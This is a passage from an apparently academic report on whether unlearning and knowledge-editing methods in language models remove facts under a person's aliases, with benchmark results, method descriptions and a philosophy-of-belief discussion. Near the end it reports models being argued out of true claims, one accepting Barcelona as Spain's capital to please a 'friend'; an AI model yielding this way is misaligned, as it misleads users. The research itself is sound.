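A model might connect "Jack Back" to the same facts as the man's other name in one of two ways. On the shared-representation hypothesis, the early layers turn both names into nearly the same hidden state, and the model adds the same facts to it whichever name the question used. On the separate-links hypothesis, the names produce different hidden states, and the model learned from different pages to add "DJ" to each. In Crimmins and Perry's terms, the model has one notion of the man under the first hypothesis and two under the second.

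Let $h(n)$ be the hidden state that the early layers produce for name $n$, and let $g(h, q)$ be the answer that the rest of the model gives to question $q$ when it starts from $h$. A shared representation means that

$$h(\text{Jack Back}) \approx h(\text{David Guetta})$$

so any change to how $g$ treats one of them also affects the other. With separate links the two hidden states differ, and training can change the answer for one without changing it for the other.

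Unlearning can also work in two places. It can change the route, so that "David Guetta" no longer produces the hidden state it used to, or it can change the fact, so that this hidden state no longer leads to "DJ". The combinations have these results:

| | Training changes the route from "David Guetta" | Training changes the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared representation** | "Jack Back" still gives "DJ" | neither name gives "DJ" |
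| **Separate links** | "Jack Back" still gives "DJ" | "Jack Back" still gives "DJ" |

A fact that disappears under both names is therefore evidence for a shared representation, provided the forget set didn't contain the alias and the model isn't generally damaged. A fact that survives under the alias is compatible with the other three combinations. Asking for Guetta's nationality under his usual name can narrow them down. If the training changed the route, the model should fail this question too, but if it changed only the link to his occupation, the model should still answer "French".

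Methods such as gradient ascent don't target either place. If every question in the forget set contains "David Guetta", a change that depends on the name is enough to meet the training objective. The retain set can encourage such a change. If it includes questions about other DJs, making "DJ" less likely in general raises the loss, but blocking one name does not. A retain set with other facts about Guetta would discourage it, because blocking his name would then raise the loss too. This follows from the training objective, but experiments are needed to show how strongly it affects real models.

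Both hypotheses may be partly right. Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy under an alias is related both to how often that alias appears in the training text and to how often the person appears there under any name. This suggests that the names share something but are not interchangeable.

### Whether two names produce similar hidden states

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) looked for shared representations directly by giving five models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, sentences that mentioned people, places and organisations. Following Meng, Geva and others, they took the hidden state at the last token of each name and checked whether mentions of the same thing formed a cluster separate from mentions of other things. A model that reads from left to right hasn't seen the rest of the sentence when it reaches the name, so they entered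 each sentence twice and took the hidden states from the second copy.

They also measured how different the names look. For two names $m_1$ and $m_2$, the measure is

$$D = \frac{L(m_1, m_2)}{\max(|m_1|, |m_2|)}$$

where $L$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one name into the other, and $|m|$ is the length of a name. "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee" score 2/13, or about 0.15. "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" score 10/12, or about 0.83.

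On a scale where 1 means perfect clusters, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.8 overall for things with several names, far better than baselines that used only the words themselves. But every model did noticeably worse when the difference between names exceeded 0.8, as it does for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 0.5 in such cases. Pseudonyms that have nothing in common with the usual name make the best alias tests, but they are also the least likely to share a representation with it.

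The same Llama 2 model scored 0.3 before its first layer, 0.81 at layer 8, and lower than that at layers 16 and 32. This fits the account that a name is linked to the person it refers to in the early layers.

These results probably overstate how much the names share in an alias test. A sentence about a basketball match helps a model identify "Taugrés", whereas "What is Jack Back's occupation?" gives it almost no context. Sakata and colleagues also reduced each hidden state to 20 numbers, using a method that picks out whatever best separates the known people and things. They showed that a hidden state contains information about identity, but not that later layers use this information to find facts.

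### Overwriting a fact under one name

Model editing is a more direct test because it changes the model. An engineer overwrites a fact using one name, then asks the model about it using another. If the names share a representation and the edit changes the fact, the model should give the new answer for both names.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark, RippleEdits, that includes a test of whether an edited fact holds under another name for its subject. One example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, then asks for the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson. They tried three methods that change a model's weights (MEND, ROME and MEMIT) and one that only states the new fact in the prompt. The new answer appeared under aliases at least 86.8% of the time for every combination of method, model and type of fact.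 They counted only edits that worked under the usual name and questions the model had answered correctly before the edit.

The edits reached descriptions far less often than aliases, although both can refer to the same person. In one set of questions, a description replaced the subject's name, such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" for Prince. GPT-2 XL gave the new answer in 38% of these cases after editing with ROME, 39% with MEMIT and 14% with MEND.

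Cao and colleagues got lower alias scores on 120 edits from the part of RippleEdits that covers well-known subjects. They don't describe checking whether the model could answer the alias questions before the edits.

| Method and model | New answer under the usual name | New answer under an alias | New answer under a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 96% | 53% | 0% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 55% | 22% | 0% |
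| ROME, Llama 2 7B | 99% | 73% | 4% |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 7B | 98% | 79% | 3% |

Cohen and colleagues report a 100% alias score for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL in the same part of the benchmark, compared with 22% here. Failed edits explain some of the gap, since the edit worked in only 55% of cases even under the usual name. But 22% is less than half of 55%, so something else must have contributed, such as aliases the model didn't know or differences in scoring. In both sets of results, edits reach aliases more often than descriptions.

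The high scores are weaker evidence for a shared representation than they seem. "Prince Roger Nelson" contains "Prince", so an edit tied to the word "Prince" could also affect the longer name. Cohen and colleagues took their alternative names from Wikidata and don't mention removing aliases that overlap with the usual name.

Low scores on an editing test don't show that the old fact survived, because the test checks whether a new answer has appeared. An alias test after unlearning checks whether the old answer is still there. Cohen and colleagues examined samples of 200 failures on all kinds of questions, for two methods on three models. The model gave the old answer in only 10% to 32% of them, and otherwise declined to answer or gave another wrong answer.

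UniEdit, the editing benchmark by Chen and colleagues, also includes aliases, but their alias results appear only in a chart, without exact numbers. They report that most methods did worse when a question combined an alias with other difficulties, such as an extra hop, than when it used an alias alone. Their printed example of an alias question asks about "geotechnics", but the text of the edit begins "Geotechnical engineering (also known as geotechnics)". The model had therefore already seen the alias during the edit, which would spoil an unlearning test.

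### Learning the name and the fact from separate pages

A model might learn from one page that David Guetta is a DJ and from another that he is also called Jack Back. If it can't combine the two facts, it will fail when asked for Jack Back's occupation.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested this with seven invented chatbots. Some training documents used 300 different wordings to describe a chatbot's task, such as Pangolin's task of answering in German. Others linked the chatbot to a fictitious company, as in "Latent released Pangolin", but never mentioned the task. The researchers then asked the model how Latent's AI assistant would reply to an English question. The model succeeded if it replied in German, although the prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German and the model could not write out any reasoning first.

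The best model, LLaMA-13B, succeeded 9% of the time on average across the seven tasks, compared with 2% for GPT-3 without this training. Berglund and colleagues call phrases like "Latent's AI assistant" aliases, but this report classes them as descriptions because they identify the chatbot by its maker.

The extra step was only part of the difficulty. Even when the prompt contained the chatbot's name, the largest GPT-3 model scored only 17% after training on the reworded descriptions. Even small models could recall what a chatbot was supposed to do, but they were much worse at acting on the description. The models did sometimes combine the documents. With one version of the prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the questions meant for Latent's assistant.

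Later models do better on an easier version of the problem. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, trained three models on invented facts, for example, that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that Copperton is famous for its lion. They then asked the models which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, again replacing a name with a description.

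One version of the training text stated each fact plainly in ten wordings. The other conveyed it indirectly. In a version of their example that uses real places, the text colours London red, Paris green and Rome blue, then says that the capital of France is green. The percentages of right answers were:

| Model | Direct question, plain text | Two facts combined, plain text | Two facts combined, indirect text |
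|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 38.8 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100 | 35.0 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 100 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

The kind of text mattered far more than the size of the model. After plain statements, all three models answered every direct question correctly but usually failed to combine two facts. These scores are well above 9%, but naming an animal is easier than behaving like a chatbot.

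Zhang and colleagues argue that plain statements mostly teach a model which words occur together. As evidence, they report that the models gave the right city about the same probability after "is not" as after "is". They also tested the idea by resetting some layers to their weights from before training. When the models had learned from plain text, their answers to direct questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while their multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. After indirect text, both kinds of answer depended on the lowest third.

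A model may therefore hold one fact in two forms, even under a single name. Training it to fail direct questions could remove the form in the middle layers, which is an association between words, and leave the more flexible form in the lower layers. This is a conjecture, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test unlearning.

Their results also raise a doubt about TOFU, whose training data consists of direct questions and answers using each author's full name. If a model learns those facts mainly as associations with the name, forgetting them may differ from forgetting facts about a celebrity, which appear in many kinds of training text.

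### Where one-hop and two-hop questions find the answer

Shah and colleagues wanted to explain why a model revealed more unlearned information when asked their two-hop questions than when asked direct ones. They used PatchScopes, a technique that turns a hidden state into words, to find the layer at which the model identifies each person or thing. They compared two prompts, one asking for the author of *The Shining* and the other for the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance.

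For the direct question, the model mostly identified Stephen King in its middle layers. For the two-hop question, it identified *The Shining* in layers 1 to 11 and King in layers 12 to 32. Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning mainly disrupts the middle layers, so it blocks the answer to the direct question but not the later step that the two-hop question relies on.

A similar explanation would fit the editing results. ROME changes a single layer, which in the experiments by Cao and colleagues was the 17th in GPT-2 XL and the 5th in Llama 2 7B. The model could identify the person from a familiar alias before that layer, as it does from the usual name. With a description, it may identify the person only after that layer, too late for the edit to affect the answer.

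But the evidence that this is why unlearning fails is thin. Shah and colleagues analysed the model before unlearning, so the results can't show which layers unlearning changed. The range from 12 to 32 also includes the middle layers, so the two kinds of question may use some of the same weights. The researchers also only observed the model. To show that the later layers cause the leak, they would have to change those layers and see whether the answer disappears. In their abstract, they present the different pathways as explaining the failures, but in the analysis they call them a "candidate explanation".

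The analysis also didn't cover aliases for King. If the explanation is right, a well-known alias should behave like the usual name, because the model would identify him equally early. An obscure alias that the model recognises only in later layers should leak more.

### Blocking an answer without removing the fact

Cao and colleagues analysed models after editing, which is closer to what a study of unlearning needs. They measured how much each part of a layer contributes to an answer $y$ by comparing its probability before and after adding that part's output $c$ to the hidden state $h$:

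$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

For example, if adding the output raises the probability of "DJ" from 0.1 to 0.4, its contribution is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. After successful edits, attention in the middle and later layers did the most to raise the probability of the new answer, while attention and feed-forward networks together lowered the probability of the old one. This is also only an observation, but it raises the possibility that an edited model still contains the old fact and suppresses it.

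Their editing method, which adjusts hidden states while the model is answering and leaves the weights alone, provides some causal evidence. On GPT-2 XL, adjusting layers 0 to 16 produced the new answer in only 2% of cases, but adjusting layers 31 to 47 produced it every time. A late intervention can therefore change an answer even though the earlier layers work as before. If unlearning acts in a similar way, and only when the usual name triggers it, the fact would remain available under any alias that doesn't trigger it.

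Moving hidden states between models could show which step unlearning changed in a particular case. A researcher would give the unlearned model the sentence "David Guetta works as a", but replace the hidden state at the end of the name with the one from the original model. If the model then answers "DJ", the rest of it can still retrieve his occupation, so the training changed how the model processes his name. If it doesn't, the training changed a later step.

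The researcher has to move the hidden state at an early layer, once it identifies Guetta but before the model has added his occupation. By the middle layers, the original model's hidden state may already contain "DJ", and moving it would give the unlearned model the answer. Swapping the hidden states for "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" at the same layer of the original model would test whether the names share a representation. If they do, the swap should have little effect on the model's answers, even for facts it can give under only one of the names.

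## Unlearning methods that aim at the person rather than the name

Suppose a model fails the alias test because it still answers "DJ" for Jack Back. The simplest remedy is to add questions about Jack Back to the forget set and repeat the unlearning. Other methods try to change how the model represents the person, which might also remove the fact under names that nobody listed. All these methods can also damage what the model knows about other people.

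### Adding names and wordings to the forget set

The developer writes each question with several names for the person and in several wordings. For 20 facts, four names and three wordings, that makes 240 questions instead of 20. She should leave at least one alias out of the training so that she can test the method on a name that wasn't used in it.

The best evidence that the choice of questions matters comes from Ma and colleagues, who unlearned 20 of TOFU's invented authors one at a time. They compared two forget sets for each author. One contained the 20 questions from which the model had learned about the author. For the other, the model wrote and answered 20 questions of its own, and the researchers kept only answers that it confirmed as correct in five separate checks. They then tested the model on the original 20 questions:

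| Method | Probability of right answers, original questions | Probability of right answers, self-written questions | Forget quality, original questions | Forget quality, self-written questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.174 | 0.101 |
| Gradient difference | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.360 | 0.118 |
| NPO with a retain set | 0.034 | 0.508 | 0.525 | 0.088 |
| Refusal training | 0.349 | 0.376 | 0.298 | 0.277 |

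TOFU's forget quality score statistically compares the unlearned model with a retain model, and higher is better. NPO had the best score when it trained on the original questions and the worst when it trained on the self-written ones. A method can therefore work very well on the facts in its forget set but leave many other facts about the same person accessible.

Ma and colleagues measured how much of the original material a self-written set covers. They matched each self-written question and answer to the most similar original pair. If $m_j$ is the similarity of the best match for original pair $j$, or 0 if it has none, and $T$ is the set of original pairs, then

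$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} m_j$$

The self-written sets had a coverage of only about 0.31. Replacing a quarter of their questions with original ones raised this to 0.45, and replacing three quarters raised it to 0.79. Forget quality improved with coverage for most methods, while the model's other abilities stayed about the same.

Making the set larger was less effective. Going from 10 self-written questions to 40 raised coverage from 0.21 to 0.41 but took about 36 rounds of question writing instead of one. The larger sets also damaged the model's other abilities under every method except refusal training, probably because they required more training steps. To cover aliases, a developer might therefore do better to reword some existing questions than to add hundreds of new ones.

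These results concern coverage of facts, and they support adding aliases only by analogy, since the fictional authors in TOFU have none. The coverage measure would also be a poor guide to whether a forget set includes enough names. A set with no aliases could score almost 1, because "What is Jack Back's occupation?" closely resembles the same question about David Guetta.

### Training on predictions about somebody else

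*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) introduced a method that replaces the target's name in the training text. The paper reports that making a Llama 2 model forget the books took about one hour of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with over 184,000 hours to train the model. Afterwards, the model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and his two best friends as a talking cat and a dragon.

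The unlearning only partly succeeded. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argued that removing Harry Potter was harder than the original paper had reported, and *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) showed that the model still identified him as J. K. Rowling's character when asked in Russian, with his name written in Cyrillic.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. To make a model unlearn his birthplace, the developer replaces his name in the text "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in" with "Paul Marston" and records which words the original model predicts next. She then trains a copy of the model to make the same predictions after the unchanged text. The copy learns to treat Wattenbach as someone it has no specific information about. Other names in the text stay as they are, so the model can keep unrelated facts, such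 as that Rantzau is in Holstein.

Their extended version has five steps:

1. Replace the target's name in the text with another person's name.
2. Ask the original model to complete a passage about that other person, and record its predictions for the next token.
3. Wherever the model predicts the replacement name, transfer that probability back to the target's name.
4. Repeat this with other replacement names and average the results.
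5. Train the new model to make these averaged predictions after the original text.

Let $x$ be the original text and $x^{(i)}$ the same text with the $i$-th replacement name. Let $I_i$ be the instruction to write about that person, $p$ the original model's probabilities and $R_i$ the operation that restores the target's name. With $N$ replacement names, the averaged prediction for the next token $y$ is

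$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\big[p(\cdot \mid I_i, x^{(i)})\big](y)$$

The training then adjusts the new model's weights $w$ to minimise

$$\sum_{k} \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat{p}(\cdot \mid x_{1:k}) \,\big\|\, p_w(\cdot \mid x_{1:k})\big)$$

where $x_{1:k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the text. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they are identical.

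Suppose the original model gives "DJ" a probability of 0.9 after "David Guetta is a French", but 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02 when three other names replace his. The new model learns to give "DJ" the average of those three, 0.02, after Guetta's name. This gives training a sensible target, which gradient ascent lacks.

Restoring the original name keeps the new model from answering with the replacement name. When Liu and colleagues used "Donald Trump" as the replacement for the actress Dany Robin and didn't restore her name, the model answered a question about her birth name with Trump's. Averaging over several replacement names makes the model less likely to learn a single false biography. With one replacement name, the model described Benedetto Varchi, a historian and poet of the Italian Renaissance, as a Swiss-Italian physician. With 20, it responded that it couldn't find anyone by that name.

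On TOFU, using a single replacement name produced a model more like one never trained on the authors than averaging over many names did, because averaging made the probabilities of right and wrong answers unusually similar. A developer who wants to match a retrained model may therefore prefer a single name, though many names may be better if the goal is for the model to answer that it doesn't know.

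### Why the replacement must not be an alias

The alias test and this method both put a different name into a sentence, but the test uses another name for the same person, so the right answer stays the same, while this method needs the name of a different person. If a developer replaced "David Guetta" with "Jack Back" without knowing that it is Guetta's alias, the original model might still predict "DJ", and the training would preserve the fact it was supposed to remove. Liu and colleagues used names made up by GPT-4, such as Ann Drummond, after finding that lesser-known names worked better.

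Aliases in the training text can cause the same problem. Suppose a passage about José Batlle y Ordóñez also calls him Pepe Batlle, and the developer replaces only the longer name. The original model may still predict true facts about him from "Pepe Batlle", and the new model then learns to repeat them. The developer should replace every name for him in the passage and check that the remaining details don't identify him.

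Liu and colleagues included this method in their nine-person alias test, but the training text contained some of the aliases.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the model on invented biographies of the targets instead of their Wikipedia pages, and the unlearning worked about as well. A developer might therefore be able to cover more names by having a model write a fictitious biography for each alias, even if the name rarely appears in real text. Liu and colleagues didn't try this, so it would need a test with aliases left out of the biographies.

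### When the form of the question matters

How well an unlearning method works can depend on the form of the question as well as the name. Ye and colleagues built the ORT benchmark from RWKU's 200 famous people, with four types of question. Plain and fill-in-the-blank questions require the model to give the answer in words, while multiple-choice questions require only a letter. The last type asks the model to spell out the answer one character at a time, so that it can't use the tokens whose probability the training lowered.

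They unlearned one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people. The table shows how much the probability of the right answer fell for Llama 3 8B, as a percentage of its original value. The last column shows the same for plain questions about facts the model should have kept.

| Method | Plain | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out | Plain, should be kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
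| Gradient ascent | 42.47 | 48.95 | 20.03 | 14.62 | 8.43 |
| NPO | 46.81 | 53.37 | 19.63 | 17.33 | 6.35 |
| Refusal training | 58.12 | 34.03 | 5.67 | 19.23 | 48.11 |
| Training to prefer refusals | 48.89 | 27.32 | 4.45 | 11.63 | 33.03 |
| Concept redirection | 71.47 | 59.62 | 24.50 | 28.72 | 3.47 |

Refusal training used plain questions, and its effect weakened as the format moved away from them. It also nearly halved the correct answers to plain questions that it should not have affected, which suggests that the model had partly learned to refuse plain questions, regardless of the person they were about.

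The multiple-choice column makes the difference look somewhat larger than it is, because a model that knows nothing can still guess. If the questions had four options, the reduction after correcting for guessing was about 9% for refusal training, 31% for gradient ascent and 38% for concept redirection. Refusal training still did very badly, but gradient ascent looks less dependent on the format.

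These tests changed the format but not the name. A developer whose model fails under an alias should also try other formats under the usual name, because adding aliases to a set of plain questions won't fix a method that works only on plain questions.

### Redirecting one person to another

Ye and colleagues propose concept redirection as a remedy. They reasoned that a developer can't train on every possible question, but that all questions about Stephen King should activate the model's representation of him. Their method, ROCR, changes the model so that his name activates the representation of someone else, such as Donald Trump.

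The developer first gives the model five sentences containing "Stephen King". At the last token of the name, she records the activity inside a feed-forward network in one of the early layers, and averages it over the sentences to get a pattern $k_{\text{King}}$. She also records the average hidden states at that layer for King and for Trump, $h_{\text{King}}$ and $h_{\text{Trump}}$. The network multiplies the pattern by a matrix of weights, $W$, and adds the result to the hidden state. The new matrix, $\hat{W}$, should satisfy

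$$\hat{W}k_{\text{King}} \approx W k_{\text{King}} + (h_{\text{Trump}} - h_{\text{King}})$$

so that the network's output moves the hidden state from King towards Trump. For other patterns, $\hat{W}$ should give the same output as before. Ye and colleagues estimate these from 100,000 Wikipedia entries and restrict the change to directions that those patterns don't use. They can calculate the new weights directly, without training, which took 21 seconds per person in their tests. One of the methods they compared it with took up to 40 minutes.

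The redirected model answered that King's first novel was *The Art of the Deal* and that his family settled in Queens when he was 11. On Llama 3, redirection removed more of the targeted knowledge than the other four methods in every format, and it did less damage to answers to plain questions that it should not have affected. On Mistral 7B, NPO lowered the probability of the right answer more than redirection did in two formats, but it also did much more damage to other knowledge.

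Much of the knowledge remains after redirection. On multiple choice, Llama 3 gave the right option an average probability of 54% after redirection, down from 71%. The method also makes the model produce false statements about real people, such as calling someone the 45th president of the United States. A person who asked a company to remove his birthplace might object to that. Ye and colleagues also tried redirecting to an internal state that makes the model refuse to answer. This removed about as much knowledge, though the results varied more between formats.

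They did not test whether redirecting "Stephen King" also affects questions about Richard Bachman. Two of their examples use the variants "Stephen Edwin King" and "King", but both end in the same word as the usual name, and the method reads the representation at the end of the name. In another example, the expected answer to a question about King's pseudonym is "Richard Bachman". The redirected model didn't give that answer, but this shows only that the alias was missing from its output.

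Redirection should reach an alias if the two names already share a representation in the layers it changes. Ye and colleagues changed layers 4 to 6, and the clustering results from Sakata and colleagues suggest that this may be too early for some aliases. If the representation of "Richard Bachman" comes to resemble that of "Stephen King" only after layer 6, the redirection will miss it. Ye and colleagues found that the method worked best in fairly early layers, but they chose the layers using questions with the usual name. A developer could compare layers using one alias and test the result with another, or redirect each alias separately, since each redirection takes only seconds.

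### How ERUF suppresses a person's signature

ERUF, the method from *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, looks for a direction in the model's internal activity associated with the target. The researchers turned 604 facts about 11 musical acts into 5,824 prompts, which included direct questions and requests to confirm a fact, explain it or correct a false version.

They recorded the activity in the model's feed-forward networks for each prompt and averaged it over the tokens. To find the direction for Taylor Swift, for example, they subtracted the average activity for other prompts, mostly about the other acts, from the average for prompts about her:

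$$d = \mathrm{mean}(S_{\text{target}}) - \mathrm{mean}(S_{\text{others}})$$

Comparing her with other musicians should remove what they all share, such as being famous singers, and leave what is specific to her.

The second stage weakens this direction while the model is running. It splits each hidden state into a part that points along the direction and a part at right angles to it, and reduces only the first. The strength of the reduction depends on how unusual the first part is. If $z$ is its size in standard deviations from the average, the strength is

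$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.6(z - 3)}}$$

This gives about 4% of full strength at $z = 1$, half at $z = 3$ and 96% at $z = 5$. Prompts barely related to the target should therefore pass through almost unchanged.

The third stage trains the suppression into the model so that the added step is no longer needed. Whenever the suppression triggers, the researchers save the prompt, the original answer and the answer under suppression. They then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to prefer the second answer. The training also penalises the original facts and the words in the target's name, and includes about 800 unrelated prompts to help protect the model's other abilities.

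The two penalties seem to matter. On one of the paper's measures, the probability of words associated with the target fell to 7% of its original level after unlearning with the full method. It rose to 128% without the penalty on the name and to 110% without the penalty on facts, although the model rarely named the target in either case. ERUF therefore relies on training the model directly not to say the name as well as on finding a direction for the person, so its success at avoiding names is partly a result of that training.

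ERUF was also less consistent across models than its results on Llama 3.1 8B suggest. After unlearning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model never named the targets, but the words associated with them became about three times as probable as before.

Unlike the other methods here, ERUF has a test designed around aliases that weren't subjects in its training prompts, which used each act's usual name. Recovery under those aliases fell sharply, but the scoring doesn't show how many correct facts survived.

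### Forgetting the wrong people

A method that targets more than a person's usual name may also affect other people. Replacing every "Potter" in a text, for example, would also rename Harry's parents, James and Lily. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk with software that finds which expressions refer to the target.

In one of the paper's examples, models that had unlearned Benedetto Varchi were asked about the industries of Montevarchi, an Italian town whose name contains his surname. A model trained with gradient ascent produced "Vargese Vargese Vargese", and one trained with NPO talked about Montepulciano, another town. A model trained with the paper's own method, using 20 replacement names, correctly mentioned wool and silk. Varchi's Wikipedia page links to Montevarchi, so the other two models' errors could come from that link rather than the similar name.

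Damage can also spread to people who share neither a name nor a connection with the target. When Ma and colleagues unlearned one invented author, the overlap between the model's answers about other authors and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.73 with NPO and to 0.08 with refusal training. The retain set contained general trivia but no other authors, and the model still answered the trivia well. A developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed that the model had almost stopped answering questions about authors.

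ERUF may also affect people other than related musicians. In one test, after unlearning five people, including Barack Obama and Beyoncé, the researchers measured how often the model named five others they hadn't yet unlearned. According to their table, the rate fell from 80% to 57%, and for Angelina Jolie from 83% to 33%. Elsewhere the paper describes the rate before the second round of unlearning as near zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both accounts suggest that the first round affected people it wasn't meant to.

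ERUF's penalty on names is especially worth checking for the band Queen, because "queen" is also an ordinary word. A model that has learned to avoid the word might have trouble answering questions about Elizabeth II or chess. Redirecting "Stephen King" could also affect other people named King, since the method reads the representation at that word. Ye and colleagues tested a lot of knowledge that the model should keep, but they don't report results for namesakes separately.

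### A small retain test

To find out whether the damage follows the name or the connection with the target, a tester can choose people who differ in these two respects. For Stephen King, they might be:

| | Shares the surname | Doesn't share the surname |
|---|---|---|
| **Related to him** | Tabitha King, novelist and his wife | Joe Hill, novelist and his son |
| **Not related to him** | Billie Jean King, tennis player | Serena Williams, tennis player |

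The tester needs several people of each kind, and several facts about each person that the original model can state correctly. The facts shouldn't mention the target, since a developer who wants to remove everything about King may want that to include whom he married. The tester then calculates a survival rate for each kind of person.

Suppose 95% of the facts survive for people like Serena Williams, 60% for people like Billie Jean King and 93% for people like Joe Hill. Then the method is reacting to the surname. If instead 93% survived for people like Billie Jean King and 60% for people like Joe Hill, the method would be damaging the model's recall of facts about Stephen King's family. Low survival in all four groups would indicate general damage. People in the same row should have similar occupations and be about equally famous, because facts about obscure novelists may be easier to lose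 than facts about tennis champions.

Two further groups are useful: works and characters whose names contain the same word, such as *The King's Speech* and King Kong, and people with exactly the same full name, who are the hardest case. A British economist is also called Stephen King, so a question about him has to include his profession for the model to tell which man it concerns. If the model could answer such questions before unlearning but now treats them as questions about the novelist, the method has blocked the name for everyone who has it.

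If the test reveals damage, the developer can add some of these people to the retain set and train again. She should then test with different namesakes and relatives.

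## Where model knowledge differs from reported belief

Lois Lane can believe that Superman flies and Clark Kent doesn't because she doesn't know they are the same person. A similar gap can explain why an unlearned model gives conflicting answers under two names it doesn't link, but not when the model still identifies Jack Back as David Guetta.

### A contradiction that Lois avoids

Suppose that an unlearned model gives these answers in three separate conversations:

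1. Jack Back and David Guetta are the same person.
2. Jack Back is a DJ.
3. David Guetta is not a DJ.

A person who said all three would be contradicting herself, and unlike Lois, she wouldn't be missing information that could explain the contradiction. We would suspect that she was joking or hadn't thought about her answers. Kripke's disquotational principle doesn't let us infer her beliefs from those answers, because it covers only people who are sincere and have thought about what they are saying.

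Ordinary belief reports don't fit the model well either. "It believes that David Guetta is a DJ" conflicts with the third answer, and "It believes that David Guetta is not a DJ" is hard to reconcile with the first two. On Frege's account, it might be true that the model knows that Jack Back is a DJ but not that David Guetta is, since a thinker can fail to combine three thoughts. But saying so would be misleading, because when we say something like this about Lois, listeners assume that she doesn't know who Clark Kent is, and the same assumption about the model would be wrong.

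Part of the difference comes from testing the model in separate conversations. Lois remembers what she said a minute ago and might notice a conflict. The model starts each conversation from the same weights with no memory of the others, so it can't compare its answers. If all three statements appeared in one conversation, a capable model might well notice that they conflict.

To check whether a model fails because it doesn't know that two names belong to the same person, a tester can tell it so in the prompt. She puts "Jack Back is David Guetta" before the question about David Guetta's occupation. As a control, she asks the same question after "This list contains the names Jack Back and David Guetta". If the right answer returns only after the first sentence, the model, like Lois, was probably missing the link. If it returns after either sentence, seeing the alias was probably enough.

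### Answers that change when the name doesn't

Opacity is a property of sentences that report beliefs, so a model's answers can't be opaque, though they can be evidence for or against an opaque report about the model. The logic of opacity also covers only the choice of name, not other changes in wording. Lois would presumably give the same answer to "Does Superman fly?" and "Can Superman fly?", but a model may not.

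Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a model that researchers edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers adds that the model handled "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately, although they are words for the same thing.

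A model's answer can also depend on the rest of the conversation. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five well-established claims, such as that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. The models defended the claims at first, and the researchers then appealed to friendship or argued that a language model can't really know anything. In one conversation, a model agreed that friends trust each other and went on to accept that Barcelona is the capital. Some newer models held out longer, but the researchers got models in both groups to withdraw or suspend their original claims.

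A wrong answer under "David Guetta" doesn't show by itself that a model lacks the fact, just as those models' answers about the capital of Spain don't show that they never knew it.

To blame the name, a tester has to show that changing it matters more than changing the wording. In this invented example, the numbers are the probabilities that two unlearned models give to "DJ":

| | David Guetta | Jack Back |
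|---|---|---|
| Model A, first wording | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Model A, second wording | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Model B, first wording | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Model B, second wording | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A tester who used the first wording for David Guetta and the second for Jack Back would get 0.10 and 0.70, respectively, from both models. But changing only the name adds 0.50 for model A, which resembles Lois, and 0.10 for model B, which doesn't because its answers depend mainly on the wording.

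Belief reports also differ from a model's answers in their degrees. Philosophers speak of degrees of belief, but the probability a model gives a word isn't one. If a model gives "DJ" a probability of 0.3 and "musician" 0.6, the split may reflect two acceptable descriptions of Guetta's job rather than any uncertainty about what he does.

A refusal is also a poor guide to what the model has lost. When in-context unlearning makes a model say "I don't know", this resembles what Stalnaker called acceptance. *Against fragmentation* (Norby, 2014) gives the example of a listener who hears "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat". The listener knows that the tooth isn't gold but goes along with the remark to keep the conversation moving. Similarly, a model that says "I don't know" as instructed may still know about Guetta.

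### Fragmented belief

A different philosophical tradition starts from people who don't draw on all their beliefs at once. It goes back to David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) and Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984). In an example Norby adapts from Lewis, Magellan believes that Apple Street runs north-south, Banana Street runs east-west, and the two streets are parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but he has never had all three in mind at once. He sometimes gives directions based on the first two, and sometimes on the third.

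On this view, Magellan's beliefs are divided into fragments, each of them consistent, and his situation determines which one guides him. Stalnaker thought that all of a person's actions could be rational in this way, even if they weren't all based on a single view of the world. The model with the three conflicting answers is more like Magellan than like Lois.

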